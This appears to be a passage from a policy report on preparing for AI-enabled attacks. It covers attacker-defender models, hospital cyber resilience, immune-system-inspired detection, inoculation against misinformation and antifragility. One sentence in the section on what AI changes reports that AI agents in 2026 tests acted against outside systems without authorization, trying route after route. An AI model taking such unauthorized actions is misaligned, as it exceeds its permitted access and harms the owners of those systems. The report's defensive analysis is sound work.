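½ × (0.2 × 100) + ½ × (0.5 × 95) = 33.75

An attacker who can see the defences strikes the site where he expects to destroy more. Before the hardening, he expects to destroy 50 at the first site and 47.5 at the second, so he chooses the first. Hardening reduces the figure at the first site to 20, so he attacks the second instead. The expected loss falls by only 2.5, from 50 to 47.5, which is a sixth of the reduction that the same spending achieves against a random hazard.

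The defender could also divide the money. If half as much hardening has half the effect, the success rate at each site falls to 35 per cent.

| Plan | Loss if a hazard strikes at random | Loss if an attacker picks the better target |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 48.75 | 50 |
| First site hardened to 20% | 33.75 | 47.5 |
| Both sites hardened to 35% | 34.13 | 35 |

Concentrating the money is slightly better against chance, but dividing it is much better against the attacker. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives a general rule of this kind for defences whose effect grows in proportion to spending. A planner should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary. Neither approach matches the common practice of allocating money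 in proportion.

The example also shows the danger of setting priorities by past losses. After the first site is hardened, all the losses occur at the second. A planner who goes by past losses will move the protection there, the attacker will return to the first site, and the expected loss will go back to 50, the same as with no protection. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, suggests that occasional small attacks can be a sign of a successful defence, because attackers may have given up on the targets that matter most.

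### What attacker-defender models recommend

An attacker-defender model includes the attacker's choice in the calculation. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a version with three steps. The defender chooses which parts to protect (w), the attacker sees this and chooses which parts to destroy (x), and the operator then runs what is left as cheaply as possible (y). The best defence solves

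min over w, max over x, min over y: cost(w, x, y)

They applied it to a test power grid with 69 lines, in which the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, nearly all of it from unmet demand. The best defence reduced this to $421,028. It covered only two of the four lines in the original worst attack, because protecting those two made the other two less attractive to the attacker. Protecting all four and using the remaining protection as well as possible would result in a cost of $538,192, almost 28 per cent more than with the best defence.

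Concentrating protection on a core of critical components is sometimes better than spreading it widely. In a model of the Louisiana section of the US oil reserve, destroying the two storage sites stopped all output. Once the defender protected a core of critical components, an attacker had to destroy at least seven others to cut output below half. This resembles the targeted removal of hubs from a network, except that the model calculates how much oil still flows rather than only counting links.

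Bier's model also implies that a defender may do best to leave some sites undefended. When there are many similar targets, hardening each one achieves little. If the defender in the two-site example spread the same budget over 100 sites, the attacker's success rate at each would fall only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. The defender would do better to protect a few targets that stand out or to make attacks more costly. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, considers measures such as intelligence and border defence, which protect every site at once if they succeed.

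Bier assumes that attackers weigh an attack against other uses of their time and money. Suppose the attacker values the two sites as the defender does and will attack only if he expects to gain at least 40. With both sites hardened to 35 per cent, he can expect 35 at most, so he does not attack. If only the first site is hardened, he still attacks the second.

These models differ on whether a defender should keep defences secret. In Bier's model, the defender does better by announcing them, because this steers the attacker towards less damaging targets. Brown and colleagues modelled the border near Yuma, Arizona, and found that visible patrols and sensors raised the chance of detecting an infiltrator only from 4 to 11 per cent, while one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 per cent. Brown and colleagues put little trust in the absolute figures and expected infiltrators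 to learn about the hidden measures eventually. Bier accepts that secrecy can help when a defence cannot be divided, as with air marshals, who can travel on only some flights.

### If the attacker is not so clever

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly and will do as much damage as possible. They call this assumption "strong but prudent", because a less capable attacker can do no more damage than the model predicts.

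This is true of a given defence, but another defence might have been better against the attacker who actually comes. Suppose he cares only about the first site, perhaps because it is famous. Hardening that site alone reduces the expected loss to 20, whereas dividing the money leaves it at 35. If q is the probability that he is fixed on the first site, and otherwise he picks the better target, concentrating the money gives an expected loss of

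20q + 47.5(1 − q)

This is below 35 only if q is more than about 45 per cent. A defender who is unsure should therefore divide the money, but one with good intelligence about a particular attacker might reasonably choose not to.

Bier assumes a less informed defender, who is uncertain which targets the attacker values, although the attacker can see the defences. Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the attacker is fully rational. Shan and Zhuang (2013) call it "limiting" in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* and model attackers who are only partly strategic. Qian, Haskell and Tambe cite evidence in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that terrorist groups avoid risk, so they may prefer a less valuable target they are sure to destroy over a more valuable one that might withstand the attack.

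### What AI changes

A hospital's count of cyberattacks over the past five years mostly reflects attackers who lacked today's tools. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, open models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, which suggests that these tools will keep spreading quickly. A planner could try to model this trend, as hydrologists do with the climate, but a single open model release can change attackers' abilities within a day.

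Even a record of how often attacks succeed may become useless if attackers become more capable. If AI made the less skilled attackers in Brown and Cox's table as capable as the skilled ones, the success rate of attack B would rise from 11 to about 91 per cent with no change in the defences.

The Institute's tests cannot supply the missing frequencies. They measure what AI models can do on set tasks, not how many people will attack, whom they will target, or how well a particular hospital's defences would hold. The results are better suited to attacker-defender models, which require information about what an attacker could do. Brown and colleagues want civilian planners to prepare for what is possible instead of what experts consider likely. With AI, the list of possible attacks may grow faster than any budget, so planners still have to decide which losses they most need to prevent.

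AI also makes it easy to attempt an attack many times, as Epoch AI's test on Firefox showed. If each attempt on a site has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent at an unhardened site. Hardening that looked effective against one attack therefore adds very little protection against repeated attacks.

Attempts are often not independent, which favours the defender. If staff need a physical key to log in, an attacker with a stolen password may fail the tenth time for the same reason as the first. Defences that close a route completely therefore remain more effective against attempts that take little effort than defences that only reduce the odds of success. An attacker may still look for another route, or put more effort into the same one. Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that an efficient defence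 depends on predicting how hard an attacker will try, but that most models with an attacker who responds give him only a few options, such as whether to attack.

If attempts become cheap enough, some attackers will start to resemble natural hazards. A gang that sends the same AI-written email to every hospital in the country does not have to choose a target, so a hospital that trains its staff to spot the email does not divert the attack to a neighbour. In the two-site example, hardening the first site reduces the expected loss from an attacker who can strike both sites from 97.5 to 67.5. This saving of 30 is twice what the same hardening achieved against a random hazard. Last month's figures for such attacks may be a fair guide to next month's, but not to next year's.

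Whether one organisation's security harms or helps others also depends on the type of defence. Bier warns that separate owners may spend too much on security because each pushes attackers towards the rest. For example, a guard at one warehouse may drive thieves to the warehouse next door. But Bier notes that computer security can have the opposite effect, since a protected computer does not pass a virus on to others. Owners who ignore this benefit will spend too little. A software fix also resembles Powell's border defence, because a vendor can send the same fix to every customer.

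In 2026 tests, AI agents acted against outside systems without authorization, and such events are hard to classify as either accidents or attacks. They are not random, even without a human attacker, because an agent that tries one route after another until it finds an opening will get in through the weakest system it can reach. The average strength of the defences is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

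### Hospitals do not need to know the cause

Defenders of natural-hazard planning have a good answer to much of this criticism. A burns unit treats people the same way whether lightning or an arsonist started the fire. Shelters, emergency generators and repair crews are useful after a storm or an attack on the power grid, and regular storms give the crews practice. All of these resources are useful even if planners can't predict who will attack or where.

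The critics largely agree. Brown and Cox want governments to spend less effort on guessing where the risk is greatest and more on calculating which investments would best help infrastructure keep working or recover. They welcome the 2007 shift in American homeland security strategy towards resilience, which they say limits the harm from attacks, natural disasters and accidents. In *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures*, Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) use the same family of models to improve how infrastructure operates during disruptive events in general. The operator's step in these models is to run what is left as well as possible, whatever caused the damage.

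Response and recovery need some changes when an attacker causes the disruption. Unlike a storm, an attacker who wants a ransom has a reason to destroy a hospital's backups first, so an offline copy is essential. An attacker may also wait until a storm has filled the wards, so planners who treat the two events as independent will underestimate the chance that they happen together.

Restoration can also take longer after an attack than after a natural hazard. An electrician can usually replace a flood-damaged switchboard with the same model, but restoring the same software after a cyberattack may let the attacker back in, so technicians have to find out how the attacker got in before they reconnect everything. A hospital that bases its plans for cyberattacks on how long it took to recover from past power cuts will probably allow too little time. Measures that adapt after each attack may shorten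 the search, much as the immune system responds faster to an infection it has fought before.

These measures are harder to size without a return period. The town's planners could compare the cost of the wall with an average annual loss, but a hospital has no comparable figure for AI-enabled attacks. It can still time its technicians as they rehearse rebuilding every system from the offline copy. If the rehearsal takes nine days, the hospital needs enough paper charts and trained staff for at least nine days, regardless of how often attacks happen.

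## The immune system as a model for defence

Several fields have tried to copy how the immune system recognizes and remembers infections. Computer scientists imitated the cells that recognize intruders, and psychologists imitated vaccination. In this report's terms, the immune system is robust because the skin keeps out most germs without changing, and it has adaptive capacity because the body develops new defences.

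### How the body fights an infection

When someone cuts a finger, bacteria get past the barrier of the skin. The innate immune response is fast but general. Within hours, white blood cells attack anything with features that many bacteria share, such as parts of their cell walls.

The adaptive response is slower and more specific. The body makes vast numbers of B cells and T cells by randomly joining gene segments, so different cells have receptors of different shapes. Only a few cells have receptors that fit a given bacterium, but those few multiply. A cell that divides twice a day has about 16,000 descendants after a week. Some of them survive for years as memory cells, which makes the response to a second infection much faster.

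Receptors with random shapes sometimes fit the body's own proteins. The thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, tests new T cells against these proteins and destroys most of those that react strongly. The resulting lack of response to the body's own proteins is called tolerance. After an infection, most of the immune cells that multiplied to fight it die, and regulatory T cells restrain others. When tolerance fails, the immune system attacks healthy tissue. In type 1 diabetes, for example, it destroys the cells that make insulin.

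### Detectors that ignore normal files

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues imitated the test in the thymus to detect computer viruses. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Most virus detectors at the time searched for patterns from known viruses, so they could miss new ones. Forrest and colleagues wanted to detect any change to a file, whatever its cause.

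The negative selection method first cuts a clean file into short strings of ones and zeros. A program then generates random strings and discards any that match a piece of the file. The remaining strings become detectors, and if one later matches a piece of the file, the file has changed.

Suppose the pieces are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. The program discards the candidate detector 1000 because it matches 0000, and keeps 1101 because it matches none of the four. If a virus then changes 0000 to 1100, 1101 matches the altered piece and raises the alarm.

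In their main tests, the strings were 32 digits long and two random strings had about a 5 per cent chance of matching. The chance that 46 detectors all miss one altered string is therefore

(1 − 0.0502)⁴⁶ ≈ 0.09

This formula does not depend on file size, so 46 detectors can protect a large file as well as a small one. A real virus called Timid was easier to catch because it added 300 bytes to the file. Ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials.

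Generating the detectors takes the most computation, and the work grows with the size of the file because a larger file matches, and so rules out, more candidates. To obtain 46 detectors, Forrest and colleagues had to try about 70 candidates for a file of 8 strings and about 35,000 for one of 128.

Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, tested negative selection on real network traffic. They described each connection by 33 measurements and trained the program on 154 normal connections. When they let detectors match loosely, the program found no valid detectors in a day. With stricter matching it found 1,000 in about 20 hours, but these caught less than 16 per cent of the connections in each simulated attack and flagged about 13 per cent of previously unseen normal connections.

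Kim and Bentley estimated that generating enough detectors to catch 80 per cent would take 1,429 years. The formula they used implies about 160 years at the setting they chose, which is still impractical.

Researchers later removed much of this computation. Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, showed that a program can produce the same classifications without generating any detectors, by building one compact structure in their place. Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, found that negative selection did slightly better on average across 14 datasets than the other techniques he tried.

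A faster program does not help if normal behaviour keeps changing. Forrest and colleagues said their method was best suited to data that stay fairly stable. A hospital's network traffic changes whenever it hires staff or buys a new AI service, and a detector trained on last year's traffic may flag the new traffic as an attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI company screens requests to its model for hacking attempts. One request in 10,000 is an attack. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests. The table shows what happens to a million requests.

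| Requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are correct. Catching every attack would add one correct alarm. To make half the alarms correct, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

It could also run a second detector of the same quality on the flagged requests. If the two detectors made independent errors, about 98 attacks and 100 legitimate requests would remain flagged. But research on correlated errors suggests that two AI detectors may well be wrong about the same requests.

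Most of the detector's alarms are false mainly because attacks are rare. If one request in 100 were an attack, half of the original detector's alarms would be right. A company might therefore reasonably block more requests during a wave of attacks than in an ordinary week.

Spending five minutes on each of the 10,098 alarms would take staff about 840 hours. If the company instead blocked every flagged request automatically, it would turn away about 100 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped. Many of those legitimate requests would come from people whose work resembles an attack, such as the developers who search Firefox for security flaws. Blocking them would weaken the defence against real attackers, much as the immune system damages the body it should protect when someone has an autoimmune disease.

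False positives may also affect some users more than others. An overall rate of 1 per cent could mean 0.5 per cent for nine-tenths of users and 5.5 per cent for the other tenth, who write in a language the detector handles badly. Such errors are easier to tolerate when the response is mild, such as asking a user to confirm who they are, than when it is closing the account.

### Sharing what one victim has learned

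One person's immune memory does not protect others, so people had to invent vaccination to share protection. Computers can share it more directly. If one of 100 hospitals finds an attacker's program on its network, its technicians can compute a signature, a short code derived from the file, and send it to the other 99. Security software at those hospitals can then block the same file before it runs.

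Sharing a malicious file's signature helps other hospitals only if the attacker uses the same file again. Changing a single character in the file usually changes its signature completely, and AI makes it easy to rewrite the program for each hospital. The hospitals could instead share a description of the attacker's behaviour, such as deleting backups and then encrypting files. Behaviour is harder for an attacker to change, but a technician doing routine maintenance may do the same things, so this approach may cause more false alarms.

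Members also share each other's mistakes. If one hospital wrongly lists a common medical program as malicious, all 100 may block it on the same morning. CrowdStrike's faulty file was likewise an update to what its software looked for.

Forrest and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave each computer its own set of detectors, so a virus that got past one computer's detectors might not get past another's. They noted that people differ in a similar way, because their genes affect which fragments of a germ their T cells can recognize. The hospitals could combine the two approaches by sharing signatures quickly, having a few members test each one first, and keeping some detectors of their own.

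### Inoculation against manipulation

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to disease. Inoculating people this way involves warning them that someone may try to mislead them, showing them a weakened example, and explaining what is wrong with it.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five 90-second videos about common manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. In six randomized experiments with 6,464 Americans, people who watched a video were better than a control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. In the five main experiments, the improvement ranged from 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The videos had a smaller effect, of 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations, on which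 posts people said they would share, and this effect was not always statistically significant.

The researchers also showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers to name the technique in a headline. Viewers did about 5 per cent better than people who had not seen the video. This was slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance they would consider important. But each view cost only about five cents, so even a small effect might be worth paying for.

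Protection against misinformation fades over time. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. The effect of a text about climate misinformation fell from 0.74 standard deviations at first to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of a game was no longer statistically significant after nine days. A video had a smaller initial effect, about 0.30, but kept most of it for 29 days.

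How much people remembered best predicted how long the effect lasted. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with a booster video that repeated how to spot manipulative language and 0.26 with one that only repeated the warning, hardly more than with no booster. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation generally protects less well than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

A field study on Instagram, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, had a much better result. Young British users who saw a 19-second video were 21 percentage points more accurate at spotting emotional manipulation than those who had not, and the effect lasted at least five months. But the test used a fictitious fearmongering headline, and the YouTube study also tested only manipulative headlines, so a viewer who had become suspicious of everything would have done well on both.

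### Discernment or distrust

Laboratory studies usually include neutral posts too, and compare how people rate the two kinds. The psychologist Philip Higham warns that even with this comparison, researchers can mistake suspicion for discernment.

Suppose a reader finds manipulative headlines one standard deviation more suspicious than honest ones, on average, and flags every headline above a certain threshold of suspicion. At first she flags 31 per cent of manipulative headlines and 7 per cent of honest ones, a difference of 24 points. A video then makes her lower her threshold by one standard deviation, and she flags 69 per cent of manipulative headlines and 31 per cent of honest ones, a difference of 38 points. If the difference is her score, it has improved even though she is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

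If only five headlines in 100 are manipulative, she catches about two more of them but wrongly distrusts about 23 more honest ones, which is the same false-alarm problem with a person as the detector.

Two analyses that tried to separate discernment from suspicion reached opposite conclusions about inoculation. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more sceptical in general. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, analysed 30 experiments and found that inoculation made people more inclined to call information false but did not improve their discernment. Paying people for correct answers did improve it.

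Two of Simchon's co-authors had helped develop the 2022 videos, which is a reason for some caution about their analysis but does not make it wrong. Until someone explains why the results differ, a government should not assume that such a campaign leaves trust in honest news intact.

Results for AI-generated content are mixed too. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, inoculation lowered people's general trust in information from AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article afterwards worked better. In *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) found that inoculation made political deepfakes less credible, but that deepfakes contradicting people's existing views still increased their agreement with the false message.

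Training people to resist a persuasive chatbot looks more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. They became less susceptible to AI persuasion in realistic scenarios, without rejecting everything the AI told them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a simpler measure, a short warning before a conversation with an AI that tries to change people's views. The researchers also asked about trust in AI before and after, which should help show whether the warning works by making people distrust AI altogether.

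*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes letting people experience AI failures for themselves, because being told about them is not enough. Experience might be easier to remember, but the game Maertens and colleagues tested was also hands-on, and its effect faded quickly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Natural selection shaped the immune system over hundreds of millions of years, as enormous numbers of animals with worse defences died. The immune system protects a species better than it protects each member. Smallpox, for example, killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected, but humanity survived. A government cannot accept losses on that scale while its defences against AI improve.

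T cells also protect the body by killing cells that a virus has infected, which stops the virus from multiplying there. Disconnecting a hospital whose computers are infected may likewise protect the other hospitals on its network, but the hospital's patients have interests of their own, which cells do not. The disconnection may delay a patient's operation, so the plan has to specify who will treat that patient.

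The immune system takes a week or more to build its first adaptive response to an infection, and a person can die before then. Shared signatures have a similar weakness, because they protect only those the attacker has not yet reached. If AI agents attack all 100 hospitals within an hour, no hospital can learn from another in time. Existing barriers, such as an offline copy of the records, are then worth more than fast learning.

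Tolerance is the hardest feature to copy. The thymus can test T cells against the body's own proteins, but a society has no agreed list of what belongs in it. Roozenbeek and colleagues taught people to recognize manipulation techniques partly because it is often hard to establish what is true, especially in politics, but they acknowledge that emotional language is not always manipulative. A charity appealing for earthquake victims uses it honestly, and people will disagree about whether a political campaign does.

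Governments have also called minorities and political opponents an infection, which makes removing them sound natural. An opponent who uses AI to write leaflets is still a member of the society, even if a detector trained on the government's own messages would flag every leaflet.

The way the immune system regulates itself may be more useful to imitate than the way it attacks. The body winds down its response when an infection is over, whereas a blocked account can stay blocked for years because nobody looks at it again. An AI company could make each automatic block expire after a few days unless a person had reviewed it, and let the user appeal in the meantime. Some attackers would get back in, but the company would find out how many of its alarms had been false.

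## Antifragility and whether societies gain from shocks

People who recover from an infection are often better protected against the next one. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argued in his 2012 book *Antifragile* that many other things also gain from shocks, including cities, economies and technology. In a summary on his website, Fooled by Randomness, he writes that "the resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." He considers resilience a timid goal for policymakers. If he is right, a government that tried to prevent every AI accident could leave its society weaker.

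### More than recovery or learning

A bank that keeps operating through a cyberattack without having to change anything is robust, and one that quickly restores its service has engineering resilience. A bank is antifragile only if such attacks leave it better off than it would have been without them, so learning from them is not enough. Suppose an attack costs the bank $5 million and leads it to fix a weakness that would have cost $1 million later. The bank is still $4 million worse off, and it might have found the same weakness in a drill.

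Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, gave the idea a formal definition, which starts with fragility. Let x be a result such as the bank's yearly profit, f(x) its probability density, Ω the centre of the distribution, and K a level low enough to put the bank in serious trouble. The expected shortfall from results below K is

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all x below K

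The same integral over all x below Ω, written s⁻, measures how much results vary on the losing side. Fragility is ∂ξ/∂s⁻, or how fast the serious shortfall grows as this variation grows. A coffee cup is fragile because it survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in a single fall, and rougher handling makes a fall more likely.

The bank is robust if this rate stays below a chosen limit. To be antifragile, it must be robust on the losing side, and its gains on the winning side must grow with variation. A bank that earns more in turbulent markets but could also go bankrupt in them is not antifragile. Measuring antifragility therefore takes at least two numbers, one for losses and one for gains.

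### Why variation can hurt or help

Suppose the damage from a shock is the square of its size. A steady shock of 5 does damage of 25. If the shock is instead 0 or 10 with equal chance, its average size is still 5, but the average damage is (0 + 100)/2 = 50. Variation raises the average damage because a shock of 10 does 75 more damage than a shock of 5, while a shock of 0 does only 25 less.

Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, measure this effect by comparing the average response with the response to the average:

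gap = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)]/2 − f(x)

Here f is the response, x is the average shock and λ is how far the shocks fall above and below that average. In the example, the gap is 50 − 25 = 25. For small λ, the gap is roughly (λ²/2)f″(x), so its sign depends on which way the curve bends. A curve that gets steeper, like the square, is convex and has a positive gap. This is bad if f is damage, but if f were a benefit, variation in the example would produce a gain of 25.

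A limit on losses can also reverse the result. If insurance caps the loss at 30, shocks of 0 or 10 cause an average loss of 15, while a steady shock of 5 still causes a loss of 25. Uneven shocks now cause smaller losses than steady ones, but a society with no shocks would lose nothing. Evidence that a society does better with uneven shocks than with steady ones therefore doesn't show that it gains from shocks.

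The gap can be used to check forecasts. In an example from Taleb and Douady, a government expects unemployment of 9 per cent and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8 per cent unemployment but 550 billion at 10 per cent. If those two rates are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, so the forecast is too low by 112.5 billion.

A hospital could test its dependence on an AI triage service in the same way. Suppose patients wait an extra 10 minutes if the service fails for two hours, 20 minutes if it fails for four, and 60 minutes if it fails for six. The average extra wait for the two-hour and six-hour outages is 35 minutes, well above the 20 minutes for the four-hour outage, so a plan based on an outage of average length would underestimate the delays. This result applies only to outages of two to six hours. Taleb and West stress that antifragility also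 holds only for one variable over a limited range.

### Doses, options and selection

A body can overcompensate for stress, as when muscles grow after exercise. This depends on the dose and on time to recover. Too little exercise has no effect, and too much causes injury. Taleb and West cite research on ventilators, in which continuous high pressure harmed patients but occasional spikes could help reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs. A monthly drill with paper charts may likewise make nurses better at their job, while a three-month outage may exhaust them.

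An option to stop also makes it possible to gain from uncertainty. Suppose a hospital tries an AI scheduling tool that is equally likely to save or lose it $20,000. On average, the hospital gains nothing. If it can end the trial once it has lost $10,000, its average gain is (20,000 − 10,000)/2 = $5,000. If the tool could save or lose $100,000, the average gain with the same limit would be $45,000. The hospital therefore benefits from greater uncertainty, but only if it can stop in time, which it could not do if the tool deleted all its records on the first day.

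The third mechanism is selection, in which a group improves because its weakest members fail. In a passage that Derek Sivers quotes in his notes on the book, Taleb calls individual restaurants fragile but local restaurants as a group antifragile.

Suppose 100 software firms serve a country's hospitals. In an ordinary year, 50 careless firms each have a 20 per cent chance of a break-in, and 50 careful ones each have a 1 per cent chance. A firm that suffers a break-in closes. In a rough year, when attackers have a new AI tool, both chances double. The table shows the expected results.

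| | After an ordinary year | After a rough year |
|---|---|---|
| Careless firms that have closed | 10 | 20 |
| Careful firms that have closed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average chance of a break-in at a surviving firm in the next ordinary year | 9.5% | 8.2% |

The average was 10.5 per cent at the start, so the rough year leaves a safer sector even though no firm has improved. But it also ruins twice as many firms, and their hospitals may lose patients' data. The sector keeps its gain only if the firms that replace the failed ones are less careless than they were.

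### The argument that AI shocks can strengthen a society

For a society to gain from AI-driven shocks, several things have to be true:

1. It survives the shock with enough money, staff and trust to respond.
2. Investigators can find the cause.
3. People act on the lesson and keep acting on it.
4. The next shock comes after the changes are in place and is similar enough for them to help.

The losses avoided later must also exceed the harm already done. Suppose a shock costs $10 billion and fully applying its lesson would save $30 billion. If each of the four premises independently has a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. The expected saving is then $7.2 billion, which is less than the cost of the shock. At 80 per cent each, the expected saving is $12.3 billion, and the society gains on average.

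Air travel comes close to meeting all four premises. Urbanophile's *Antifragile*, a review of Taleb's book, quotes him saying that each plane crash makes the next one less likely. Other flights continue, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, and regulators can ground a type of aircraft. The aircraft still flying are much like the one that crashed. Future passengers benefit, though those who died do not.

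### What governments learn from disasters

Governments have a weaker record with natural disasters. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined whether American policymakers learn from them. He distinguishes learning from simply changing a policy, as Reiners (2007) notes in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*.

Congress repeatedly wrote mitigation into law, such as building codes that reduce the damage from future disasters. But between 1988 and mid-1996, spending under the main mitigation programme was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. Birkland cites a study that found four dollars of benefits for every dollar spent on mitigation. He attributes the neglect to politicians gaining more from quick, generous relief. Cheap federal flood insurance also encouraged people to build in places that flood. He concludes that officials' behaviour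 had not changed.

Some lessons did take hold for a while. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. When an earthquake did relatively little damage in Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the programme. One earthquake is weak evidence, but the programme was too new to have much more. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective. Prevention programmes may be hard to defend because nobody can see the damage they avert.

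Policymakers can also act quickly on the wrong lesson. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that emergency services performed reasonably well after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into a new Department of Homeland Security, and the focus on terrorism weakened the country's preparations for natural disasters before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Birkland acknowledges that the storm might have overwhelmed even the better-run FEMA of the 1990s, so it does not prove his case. It is still a warning against assuming that preparing for the last shock helps with the next. A government that responded to an AI-assisted chemical attack by cutting its work on outages could make the same mistake.

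An official inquiry into a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), Birkland argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to prove that someone in authority has done something. He is more hopeful in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, where he says real learning can happen if investigators guard against predictable pitfalls. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency responders, likewise finds that lessons are fairly easy to identify but much harder to learn, though its evidence that mistakes recur is anecdotal.

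### Two cyberattacks in seven weeks

Cyberattacks happen more often than major earthquakes, which gives defenders more chances to learn but less time between shocks. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. On 12 May, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock files on computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. The world survived the attack, experts soon identified the flaw, and a fix was already available.

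On 27 June another program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw as WannaCry and crippled several large companies, including the shipping firm Maersk. Organisations that had still not installed the fix had failed to act on what WannaCry showed. But NotPetya could also steal passwords from one computer and use them to enter others on the same network, including some that had the fix. So even organisations that had learned from WannaCry could suffer, because the second attack came soon afterwards and could also spread in a different way.

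This was a partial improvement, since installing the fix closed one route. Two attacks so close together cannot show whether security improved over the following years. They do make the fourth premise look doubtful for AI-enabled attacks, because AI can now turn a published fix into a working attack within hours. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes are a more encouraging example. They came from a deliberate search for flaws, so users did not have to suffer an attack first.

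### Antifragile AI systems

Some researchers want to make AI systems themselves antifragile. In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) want developers to keep stress-testing models after release, in isolated environments where failures do no lasting harm, and to share the weaknesses they find. They object to treating safety as a test that a model passes once before release, because users soon find new ways around its safeguards. They present this approach as a complement to robustness.

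Their definition compares two policies, or ways of acting, in the real world: the best possible one, and the one that looks best according to the developers' current understanding. Call the difference in results at time t the gap, Δ(t). In simplified form, they then average it over time:

R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)]/T

The system is antifragile if R falls as time passes and fragile if R rises. This is closer to ordinary learning than to Taleb and Douady's definition, because it does not require the gap to fall faster with more shocks. A team that improved its model in calm conditions would also qualify. R can also keep falling while the system gets worse, because it averages all the gaps so far. If the gap goes from 10 to 2, then 4, then 5, R falls from 10 to 6, 5.33 and 5.25, although the gap has grown since the second test.

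Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems. They rely on a theorem that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken picture of the world leads to disastrous choices. The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible, but not that they are inevitable. The case for continued testing doesn't require them to be inevitable. Jin and Lee admit that reliably shrinking the gap is an open problem.

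In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) of the bank Santander's AI laboratory looked for signs of antifragility in groups of language-model agents. They compared five arrangements, including a single agent, a debate, and an ensemble of independent analysts whose answers another agent combined. Each received 50 clean questions about banking risk and 500 altered versions with contradictions, excess detail, ambiguous wording or outdated figures. An automatic judge scored the answers, and average quality was 32 to 35 per cent lower on the altered versions in all five arrangements.

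De la Chica and colleagues then used the scores to estimate how much stress each arrangement had effectively experienced. In all five, the estimates varied more than the applied stress. They interpret this as structured variation that a future system might learn from, and call it "antifragility-compatible". The ensemble's quality fell the most, and it also had the largest result on this measure. The researchers say they detected compatibility with antifragile adaptation but did not detect improvement.

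The study does not test whether the variation is useful, because no arrangement had a chance to learn from its failures. Even the claim of compatibility is tentative, since the study's model explained, on average, less than half of the variation in the judge's scores, and noise in those scores could also have made the estimates more spread out.

### Old ideas, avoidable harm and ruin

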